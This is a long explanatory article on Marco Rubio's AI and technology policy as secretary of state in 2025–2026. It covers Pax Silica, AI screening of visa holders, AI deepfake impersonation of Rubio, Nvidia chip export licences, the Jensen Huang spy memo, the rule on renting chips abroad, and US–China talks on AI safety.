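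The plan also called for exports of the American AI stack, the administration's term for US chips, data centres, models and applications sold abroad as a package. The idea is that a country whose hospitals and ministries run on American systems will find it expensive to switch to Chinese ones later. On the same day, Trump signed an order creating the export programme. Commerce runs it and consults State, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. Rubio's formal role is to chair the Economic Diplomacy Action Group, which coordinates the loans, loan guarantees and risk insurance that could help a foreign buyer pay. That October, Commerce began asking companies how the programme should work.

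A week after the plan came out, the Democrat Elizabeth Warren and the Republican Mike Rounds wrote to Rubio and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, asking for a replacement for the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule. Commerce had announced in May that it would rescind the rule, which capped AI chip exports to most countries. The rule also required big American cloud companies that wanted easier access to foreign markets to keep at least half their AI compute at home. The senators accepted that it was too complicated, but wanted its replacement to keep "the center of gravity for AI infrastructure in the United States" and impose strong security requirements on data centres abroad, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Senators Warren and Rounds Call on Secretary Lutnick and Secretary Rubio* (2025). Otherwise, they argued, foreign subsidies would draw the most advanced AI training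 and the jobs that come with it overseas.

The senators did not mention the export programme, but their objection applies to it, because a full-stack deal usually puts American chips in a foreign data centre. The administration argues that a customer refused American equipment will eventually buy Chinese equipment. Both arguments can be right if the largest clusters stay in the United States, which the 50 percent requirement was meant to ensure. Neither secretary appears to have replied publicly.

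### Pax Silica

The State Department began its own initiative, Pax Silica, in December 2025 to align partner countries on supply chains for AI, chips and minerals. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs and a former adviser to the chief executive of the data company Palantir, runs it. At a White House mining event held at the State Department in August 2026, Rubio said Helberg "came up with something called Pax Silica", according to ANI's *Rubio Hails Helberg's Pax Silica as Key to $3B US Mining Push* (2026). Rubio said he backed it for the sake of industrial strength and national sovereignty, so that "we never depend on other countries for things we need".

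That is close to what he argued in 2019, but Pax Silica is more modest. It spreads production among friendly countries, which leaves the US depending on Japanese materials and Korean memory chips. Rubio's deputy, Christopher Landau, described this dependence as a strength when he told the second Pax Silica summit in June 2026 that no single nation holds every link in the supply chain.

The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel signed Pax Silica's founding declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India joined early in 2026, followed by Sweden, Finland, the Philippines and Norway. The EU, Germany, Greece and a group of Latin American countries joined at the June summit, and Italy signed in July. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counted 25 signatories by August, plus 35 for a separate statement in favour of spreading AI and its infrastructure.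 Taiwan has taken part but has not signed.

The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to very little. They say they will work to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, build trusted data networks, and cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each country with its own export controls. The text has no deadlines, budget or penalties, and it does not name China. When reporters pressed Helberg in December 2025 on what members would have to do, he gave few details and did not directly answer a question about cutting exports to China. An analyst quoted in Science Business' *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China* called Pax Silica "a largely symbolic gesture" and thought any investments would take five to ten years to pay off.

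At the June summit, Helberg announced Pax Pass, a system for checking and speeding up shipments of AI equipment, starting in Panama, with $50 million in US foreign assistance. He also announced a manufacturing curriculum with Stanford University, according to Prokerala's *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026). In March, the department had said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals and factories.

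It is unclear how much of this money is available to spend. For *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), Bureaucracy Times searched for records of the $250 million but could not establish that Congress had appropriated it or that the department had spent any of it. State advertised the Panama cargo project as Silicon Highway on 12 August and closed applications eight days later. By mid-November the outlet had been unable to confirm a winner or a start date. An award could exist without appearing in the records it searched, but Pax Silica's confirmed results so far are mainly diplomatic.

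The largest planned site is a 4,000-acre industrial and AI hub at New Clark City, north of Manila, which the Philippine government agreed to host. In May 2026 the head of the Philippine agency responsible for the land said that Washington had asked for US law to apply there and for diplomatic immunity for its staff, and that Manila had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said he wanted legal certainty for investors. More than 70 organisations have formed a network against the project. They warn that it could strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people (Maxwell, 2026, *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF*). Tens of thousands joined protests in November.

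In August 2026 the State Department appeared ready to make partners choose between its AI initiatives and China's rival body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. A leaked department letter warned 35 countries that they could not belong to both American and Chinese AI initiatives, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to make its allies pick a side*. This would be a much harder demand than anything in the declaration. Singapore belongs to both groups, but it was still one of the ten governments that signed a further agreement in San Francisco on 15 November. The signatories agreed to set up five working groups and to coordinate the protection of ports, power systems, data networks and sensitive manufacturing knowledge. If Washington did deliver the ultimatum, it had not enforced it against Singapore by then.

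### Reorganising the department

In April 2025, Rubio called the State Department bloated and unable to do its job, and announced a reorganisation. The decision was his own, although the White House also wanted a smaller government. His plan moved the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the economic under secretary, the post Helberg now holds. It also created a Bureau of Emerging Threats to work on cyberattacks and the hostile use of AI and space technology. This separated the security and commercial sides of technology, which the department had deliberately combined in one bureau three years earlier.

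In July the department laid off more than 1,300 people. The cuts gutted offices that had supported internet freedom, human rights and access to digital tools abroad, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2025). Pax Silica is still digital diplomacy, though with different aims, so the roundup goes too far in concluding that the US era of digital diplomacy had ended. But a supply-chain initiative does not replace the skills of the people who helped dissidents get around censorship, and Rubio had spent years in the Senate defending such dissidents in China.

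### Chinese students

In 2018 Rubio asked the FBI director about the risk from Chinese students. On 28 May 2025 he announced that the State Department would work with Homeland Security to "aggressively revoke" the visas of Chinese students, including those with connections to the Chinese Communist Party or studying in "critical fields". He also promised closer scrutiny of future applicants from mainland China and Hong Kong. About 277,000 Chinese students were then at American universities.

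Rubio did not define the critical fields or say what counted as a connection to the Chinese Communist Party. The party has around 100 million members, so a broad reading would cover many students through a parent or an old youth-league membership. A narrow reading, limited to people with ties to military research, would have added less to existing policy because Trump had already barred some graduate students with such ties in 2020. Supporters of the announcement could point to real cases of Beijing recruiting or pressuring students. Universities replied that they would lose researchers whom American laboratories, including AI laboratories, depended on.

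Trump undercut the May announcement within two weeks. After trade talks with China in June, he wrote that Chinese students using American universities had "always been good with me", and made their access part of the deal. In August he said the country would welcome 600,000 of them, more than twice the number enrolled. Rubio did not publicly disagree with him. The department does not appear to have published a count of visas revoked under the May announcement, and there is no sign of the mass revocations its wording suggested.

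The US issued 40,034 student visas to Chinese nationals, down 34 percent from 61,075 in 2024, according to figures quoted in LaChance's *Student Visas From China and India Cut in Half Under Trump* (2026). The figures come from the Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration. *Will fewer Chinese students make the US 'safer'?* (2026), an editorial attacking the report in the Chinese state outlet People's Daily Online, notes that they cover May to August 2025. Rubio's announcement may have deterred some applicants, but it cannot account for the whole fall. His department had also paused new student visa interviews worldwide for about three weeks that spring, and Indian students, whom the announcement did not mention, also received far fewer visas.

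A later restriction came from the Department of Homeland Security, which in July 2026 published a rule ending the practice of admitting students for as long as their course lasts. From 15 September they generally get a fixed stay of up to four years, so many doctoral students must apply for permission to finish, according to *Indian, Chinese students look beyond US as Trump tightens student visa rules* (General, 2026). *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules* (Chen, 2026) reports that the same rule limits Chinese journalists to 90 days at a time and that Beijing hinted it would retaliate.

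### AI review of visa holders

In March 2025 Axios reported, citing unnamed senior officials, that the State Department was starting a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Staff would use AI to search the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas or other groups that the US lists as terrorists. Later that month Rubio said that he might have revoked more than 300 visas, and that he was looking for more people to remove every day. He did not say how many of those cases started with an AI search.

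A consular officer or the secretary of state can revoke a visa at almost any time, and a separate provision lets the secretary declare a noncitizen deportable if he believes the person's presence would seriously harm foreign policy. Civil liberties groups argued that the First Amendment still protects noncitizens inside the country. They pointed to Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student whom immigration agents arrested in March 2025 after she co-wrote an article in her university newspaper criticising the university's response to the war in Gaza. A judge ordered her release six weeks later. In September another federal judge, William Young, ruled that Rubio and the homeland security secretary had violated the First Amendment by targeting pro-Palestinian students and academics for deportation. The administration contested the ruling. In October three unions sued the State Department and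 other agencies over the monitoring itself, saying their members had deleted posts and stopped speaking out.

Accuracy is a separate problem. Software that flags posts about Gaza has to distinguish support for Hamas from support for Palestinians, and endorsements from quotations or sarcasm, often in Arabic slang. FIRE, a free-speech group, said AI tools could not be trusted with such nuance. The department has not published error rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the software is wrong or how carefully officials check its results. Even a small error rate would produce many false matches across tens of thousands of people, very few of whom support a terrorist group.

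An unnamed senior official told Axios that it would be negligent to ignore publicly available information. Rubio has answered critics by saying that a visa is a privilege and that he would not have granted one to somebody who planned to disrupt a campus. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that foreigners have a right to enter, but it does not address the First Amendment objection, which concerns people already in the country, or the worry about mistakes.

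The department extended this kind of checking in June 2025, when it began requiring student applicants to make their social media accounts public. In August it said it was continuously reviewing all 55 million people with valid US visas. By January 2026 it had revoked more than 100,000 visas since Trump's return, about 8,000 of them from students. Of the student cases it had described by August 2025, most involved overstays or breaches of the law, and 200 to 300 involved alleged support for terrorism. The dispute over speech therefore concerns a small share of the revocations, though the related monitoring covers far more people.

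### Deepfakes and the counter-disinformation office

Rubio was one of the first senators to take deepfakes seriously. These are realistic fake videos or recordings made with AI. In a July 2018 speech at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, he said threatening the United States once required aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons, but a convincing fake video might now be enough to disrupt an election and throw the country into crisis. The next year he and Mark Warner wrote to eleven social media companies, asking them to set standards for identifying, labelling and removing such material.

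On 16 April 2025 Rubio closed the State Department's office for countering foreign disinformation. It had succeeded the Global Engagement Center, which tracked propaganda from Russia, China, Iran and terrorist groups until Congress let its authority expire in December 2024. Rubio said the office had cost taxpayers more than $50 million a year and had worked to "silence and censor" Americans. His main example was the center's support for outside groups, including the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that rated several conservative American news sites as risky for advertisers.

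Rubio's complaint has some basis, because a government that may not punish a newspaper should not pay someone else to drive away its advertisers. But the center's grant to the index was about $100,000, and former officials said it paid for work on foreign media. The center could not order any platform to remove a post. Ending such grants would have dealt with the problem Rubio described without closing the office. In 2023 the center had published a report on how Beijing spent billions of dollars shaping foreign news and online discussion, the kind of Chinese influence Rubio had campaigned against for years. James Rubin, who had led the center, later called the American withdrawal from this work unilateral disarmament.

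Rubio soon became a target of the technology he had warned about. Starting in mid-June 2025, someone used AI to imitate his voice and writing style and contact three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress, according to a State Department cable obtained by The Washington Post. The impostor created an account on the messaging app Signal under the name "Marco.Rubio@state.gov" and left voicemails for at least two of the targets. The department thought the aim was to obtain information or access to accounts. An unnamed official told the Associated Press that the attempts were unsuccessful and not very sophisticated. Earlier that year, a fake video had shown Rubio saying he would cut off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service.

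The closed office would probably not have stopped the calls, because it studied propaganda campaigns, not impersonation of officials. The video about Ukraine was closer to its work and to Rubio's 2018 warning. He has not withdrawn that warning, but since 2025 he has held that letting government officials decide what is false is the greater danger. He has said that the best answer to disinformation is to protect the speech that can rebut it. This view is coherent, but a convincing fake released the day before an election, the case he had worried about, leaves little time for rebuttal.

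### Visa restrictions over content rules

On the day he announced the Chinese student policy, Rubio said he would deny visas to foreign officials who censored Americans. He objected to foreign governments that threatened people over posts written in the United States or demanded that American platforms apply foreign content rules worldwide. In July he revoked the visa of Alexandre de Moraes, a Brazilian Supreme Court justice who had ordered platforms to remove accounts and was overseeing the criminal case against former president Jair Bolsonaro, a Trump ally. The restrictions also covered other judges on the court and their family members.

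In August Rubio told diplomats in Europe to lobby against the EU's Digital Services Act, according to a cable seen by Reuters. The act requires large platforms to act on illegal content and to reduce risks such as election manipulation. In December the department barred five Europeans from entering the United States. One was Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who helped create the act. The others were Imran Ahmed of the Center for Countering Digital Hate, Clare Melford of the Global Disinformation Index, and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg and Josephine Ballon of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. Rubio called them ideologues who had led organised efforts to make American platforms punish American opinions.

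His best example was Breton, who in August 2024 published a letter reminding Elon Musk of his duties under the act just before Musk interviewed Trump live on X. The European Commission distanced itself from the letter at the time. The case against the four campaigners is weaker. They had no power to regulate anyone. They published research, pressed companies and lobbied governments, all of which American law would protect if an American did it. Critics therefore accused Rubio of punishing speech in the name of free speech. French and EU leaders added that the act applies inside Europe, and that elected governments and an elected parliament had approved it.

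Ahmed's case also tested how far the policy reaches, because he was a lawful permanent resident living in the United States with an American wife and child. He sued, and two days after the announcement a federal judge temporarily barred the government from detaining or deporting him.

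## Chip sales to China and the risks of AI: Rubio inside the Trump administration, 2025–2026

Rubio could only advise on chip sales to China, and Trump came to favour allowing more sales than Rubio had wanted as a senator. Rubio has avoided disagreeing with Trump in public, so evidence that they disagree comes mostly from news reports with unnamed sources.

### Confirmation and the National Security Council

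At his confirmation hearing on 15 January 2025, Rubio said that the Chinese Communist Party had "lied, cheated, hacked, and stolen" its way to superpower status at American expense. He warned that within ten years almost everything that mattered to Americans could depend on whether China let them have it. The Senate confirmed him 99–0 on 20 January. That day, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled leading American ones. The administration's best-known response came from Trump rather than Rubio. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry.

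Trump removed his national security adviser, Mike Waltz, on 1 May 2025 and gave the job to Rubio, who stayed on as secretary of state. Nobody had held both posts since Henry Kissinger in the 1970s. The adviser runs the staff of the National Security Council, who collect the departments' views, settle the disagreements they can and refer the rest to the president. Later that month the White House placed more than 100 of these staff on leave, and Rubio defended the cuts as a return to the council's original purpose. Trump had already dismissed the council's senior director for technology, David Feith, who favoured tighter technology controls on China. The cuts left fewer specialists to check what Commerce or Nvidia told the president about chips.

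The adviser cannot issue or refuse an export licence. When the departments that review an application disagree, the Commerce official who chairs the dispute committee makes the first decision. A department that objects can appeal to a panel of more senior officials, then to the cabinet secretaries, and finally to the president. Rubio could in principle appeal a decision on a single licence to Trump, but Trump would have to agree with him, and Trump made the main decisions on Nvidia's chips himself.

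### The H20, Blackwell and H200 decisions

Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to comply with the export limits Commerce set in October 2023. In April 2025 the administration told the company it would need a licence to sell the chip there, which stopped sales. In July, after lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the administration said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that China should be able to buy enough American chips for its developers to become dependent on them. Rubio's part in the reversal is unclear.

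Rubio's reported role in the next decision is clearer. Before Trump met the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on 30 October 2025, Nvidia wanted permission to sell China a version of Blackwell, its newest generation of chips. The Wall Street Journal reported a few days after the meeting, citing unnamed officials, that Trump had considered raising the request with Xi but that his senior advisers, including Rubio, had talked him out of it. Lutnick was reportedly also among those advisers.

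The advisers' agreement settled the matter only briefly. On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, from the generation before Blackwell, if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. The H200 has more than six times the processing power of the H20 and also outperforms the slowed-down chips that Rubio had complained about to Commerce in 2023. In January 2026 BIS moved applications for the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review, according to Fenwick's *BIS Opens the Door to Increasing AI Chip Exports to China* (2026). The rule requires exporters to certify that American customers have enough supply, that Chinese orders will not take factory capacity away from them, and that the buyer has adequate security. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips.

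The State Department then pressed for tougher conditions on the licences, according to unnamed people cited by the Financial Times that February. If they were right, Rubio's department was using its role in the licence review to narrow a policy Trump had already announced. The department did not stop the sales. Nvidia disclosed that month that it had received an H200 licence, and by mid-May Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the chip.

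Few of them seem to have done so. In November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy, but that there had been "a paucity of orders" because China was trying to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

### The June 2026 testimony

Rubio gave his fullest public account of AI on 2 June 2026, before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. Republican Pete Ricketts asked him whether export controls on chipmaking equipment were critical to keeping America's advantage over China, and Rubio agreed that they were. He called the United States a global leader in AI but said its lead was "not irreversible" and would be hard to sustain, according to Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Rubio says AI advancements could 'destabilize societies all over the world'*.

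Ricketts had asked about an easier subject than chip sales. A lithography machine lets China make its own chips for years, while an H200 adds only its own computing power, so someone can support selling the chip but oppose selling the machine. Rubio's answer matched both his Senate letters and the administration's policy, and did not reveal what he thought of the H200 licences.

He also told the committee that the two governments had to talk and that Washington wanted "a period of strategic stability", although some of their struggles might last for decades. He said no country should depend on another for 90 percent of anything critical. Ommcom News' *US Must Stay Ahead Of China In AI* (2026) reports that he offered Pax Silica as part of the answer.

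Rubio then compared AI with industrialisation and automation, saying it would make workers more valuable but eliminate some jobs, including white-collar ones. He called this a political problem as well as an economic one, because over time it "could destabilize societies all over the world". In 2019 he had made a similar argument about factory closures, which he blamed largely on trade with China. He wanted America to stay ahead in AI, however, and did not propose slowing it down. He described a risk of social upheaval, not of people misusing powerful models or losing control of them.

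### The Nvidia dispute

By the time of the hearing, Rubio had reportedly warned the administration about Jensen Huang, the CEO of Nvidia, whose chips it was licensing. In spring 2026 Rubio oversaw the drafting of a classified memo saying that Huang was in a close relationship with a Chinese spy, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *Rubio Flagged Nvidia CEO’s Ties to Chinese Spy* (2026). The alleged spy is Alice Huang, no relation to Jensen Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, of diverting some of them to China. The memo drew on surveillance of Alice Huang and on a smuggling investigation into Megaspeed, and its recipients included Lutnick, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*.

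The Times also reported that Rubio warned Trump in person that May aboard Air Force One, on the way to a summit in Beijing. Jensen Huang boarded soon afterwards, at a refuelling stop in Anchorage. On 9 November Trump denied having heard about the relationship at the time, according to Raw Story's *Trump’s denial about Chinese spy derailed by new Air Force One detail* (2026). He said intelligence officials might have shown him the memo, but "it didn't make much of an impact on me".

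It is unclear whether Lutnick ignored the warning. The news that Commerce had cleared the ten Chinese companies came during the Beijing trip, which could suggest that he did. But Nvidia already had some H200 licences by February, before the memo, and it is not publicly known when Commerce decided on the ten or when Lutnick read the memo.

Some US officials see Alice Huang's contact with China's spy agency as a sign that she cooperated with Beijing, although the intelligence does not show that she passed on information, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia has told US govt it will cooperate as Rubio demands accountability* (2026). Jensen Huang acknowledged the relationship on 8 November. He later told Congress that he had never given her secrets and had not believed she was an intelligence operative. Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think that national security secrets had been compromised,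 and opened an independent investigation.

Huang resigned on 12 November. CBS News' *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) reports that Trump's officials then spent a weekend planning his return and assured the board that the administration would not treat him as a security risk. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. That day Trump said of the board, "I spoke to them and I convinced them", and added that the government had no reason to believe Huang's return was a risk (CBS News, *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia board and "convinced them"*, 2026). Rubio took no part in the effort and had privately voiced concern about it, according to allies cited by CBS (repeated in Forster, *Rubio's Fury Behind Closed Doors Exposed After Trump Defied Him*, 2026).

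In public Rubio was more careful. On 1 December he called the reinstatement a "corporate matter" that had "nothing to do" with him, according to CBS News' *Rubio says he had no involvement with Jensen Huang's reinstatement* (2026). The next day he told reporters in Brussels that Nvidia had promised to cooperate with any investigation into diverted chips, but he declined to discuss Huang's testimony to Congress. He said the issue was whether anybody had broken the export rules, and that if restricted chips had reached the wrong companies or countries, "we need to know how that happened so it can never happen again".

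This let him press for an investigation without contradicting Trump. But the two subjects are hard to separate, because if the reported memo was accurate about Alice Huang, Beijing may have had a way to reach the head of Nvidia. The government would want to know that before relying on the company's assurances about its customers.

### Renting chips in Malaysia

Much of the concern about Megaspeed involves chips that may never have entered China. A Chinese AI company that wants to train a model on Blackwell chips but cannot get a licence to install them in Shanghai might have a subsidiary in Malaysia buy them instead. That route became easier in May 2025, when Commerce said it would not enforce the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. On 31 May 2026, BIS issued guidance that a 2023 licence requirement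 still covered Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they were. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had.

The Chinese company could also rent computing power abroad. For example, a data centre operator with no Chinese parent could legally buy the chips and install them in Malaysia. Engineers in Shanghai could then log in over the internet, send their training data and download the finished model. A control on shipping chips to China would not apply because the chips stay in Malaysia, even though the Chinese company gets the same model it would have trained at home. Megaspeed sold computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including Malaysia, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

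BIS issued a rule on 16 November 2026 to close this gap. Suppliers now need a licence to provide advanced chips for a data centre anywhere in the world if it gives significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). An H200 scores about 15,800, so about 760 would reach the threshold. This is low enough to cover any large training run but high enough to exempt small customers. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.

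The rule also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it describes as carrying a higher than normal risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. The rule took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule's success will depend on how well data centres check who owns their customers, because a Chinese company could rent through a front company or split its work among several operators.

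The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule in a press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), and described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI.) A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. Rubio runs the National Security Council's staff, so the credit given to it is the strongest official sign that his side of the administration had gained influence over chip policy, but there is no public evidence that he worked on the rule himself.

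Bessent is the more visible figure. The week before, he had said Commerce was late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 and that Nvidia had stopped selling to it in June 2025.

### Talks with China on AI

While the administration tightened its chip rules, it also negotiated with Beijing over the dangers of AI. During the May summit, Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). In September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

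On 10 November a reporter asked Rubio whether serious talks had followed. He said the two sides had exchanged views "at a technical level", but that the talks were "still a work in progress" and he had nothing to announce. He thought Trump should raise the subject at the next summit. He added that each government would always act in its own interests and that "We don't work for the global order", according to IANS's *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio* (2026).

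Bessent sounded more optimistic the same day. He said the coming meeting in Shenzhen would advance a new dialogue on AI, and he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that they had also agreed on a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents. The two accounts are compatible, since Bessent was mostly describing what he expected, but he presented the talks as an achievement and Rubio, the country's chief diplomat, did not.

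Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. This is broader than President Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent did not explain how either side would check that the other was complying, and "involved" could mean anything from planning an attack to approving a machine's recommendation in a few seconds.

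### Critics and replies

Rubio talks about AI as a contest that America must win, and some researchers think this way of talking is dangerous. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners on safety. A government that expects disaster if it finishes second has a reason to shorten testing and to suspect that any limit its rival proposes is a trick.

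Supporters of a harder line reply that Beijing has not always negotiated in good faith. According to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026), Melanie Hart, a former State Department official, favours talks but said that China used earlier meetings mainly to gather information about the United States and often sent diplomats without technical knowledge of AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) attributes the failure of a 2024 meeting in Geneva partly to a mismatch between political and technical delegates, which better preparation could fix. Bessent has argued that Beijing is interested in guardrails because America is ahead. CFR's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* sets out a related strategy of tightening export controls to gain leverage in the talks.

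The Shenzhen agreement came three days after Commerce announced the remote-access rule, so competition over chips does not rule out every agreement. But this one did not require either country to give up anything it is racing for. An agreement to delay or limit the most powerful models would be a much harder test, and it is the kind that critics fear the race will prevent.

Another criticism is that export controls leak, or that they push China to build its own chips. If the allegations about Megaspeed are true, they support the first point. Rubio argued as a senator that leaks call for more complete controls, and the November rule follows that approach. Its drawback is that Malaysia and Indonesia are also potential customers for the American AI stack, and new licence requirements make American chips a less dependable choice. On the second point, weak demand for the H200 complicates the argument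 for both sides. Lutnick hoped that sales would make Chinese developers dependent, but Beijing has discouraged its companies from buying even when Washington allows it. This suggests that loosening controls now will not stop China's push for self-reliance, though the earlier controls may still have helped start it.

Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, has argued that weakening Nvidia helps China. Trump reportedly dismissed the concerns about Huang because he considers the company central to America's advantage in AI (Raw Story's *Trump officials brushed off Rubio's warning about Nvidia CEO's ties* (2026)). These arguments have some force, since no other company supplies American AI developers on the same scale. But investigating where Nvidia's chips went does not stop it from making them, and chips that reach China illegally add to China's computing power. Rubio's staff also distinguished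 between a company's interests and the country's in 2019, when the issue was the C919's American suppliers.

Zeteo, a left-leaning news outlet, criticises Rubio more personally, saying he shares responsibility for policies he reportedly opposes. The Hill, in a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Marco Rubio Quietly Aligns with China Hawks* (2026), describes him more gently as balancing his hawkish roots against his loyalty to the administration. In his defence, a president is entitled to reject advice, and an adviser who resigns cannot help stop the next sale, as Rubio reportedly helped stop the sale of Blackwell chips. But that defence depends on private advice that the public cannot check. Rubio has stayed in both jobs while the administration licensed the H200, and he has not said publicly whether he thinks China should have it.
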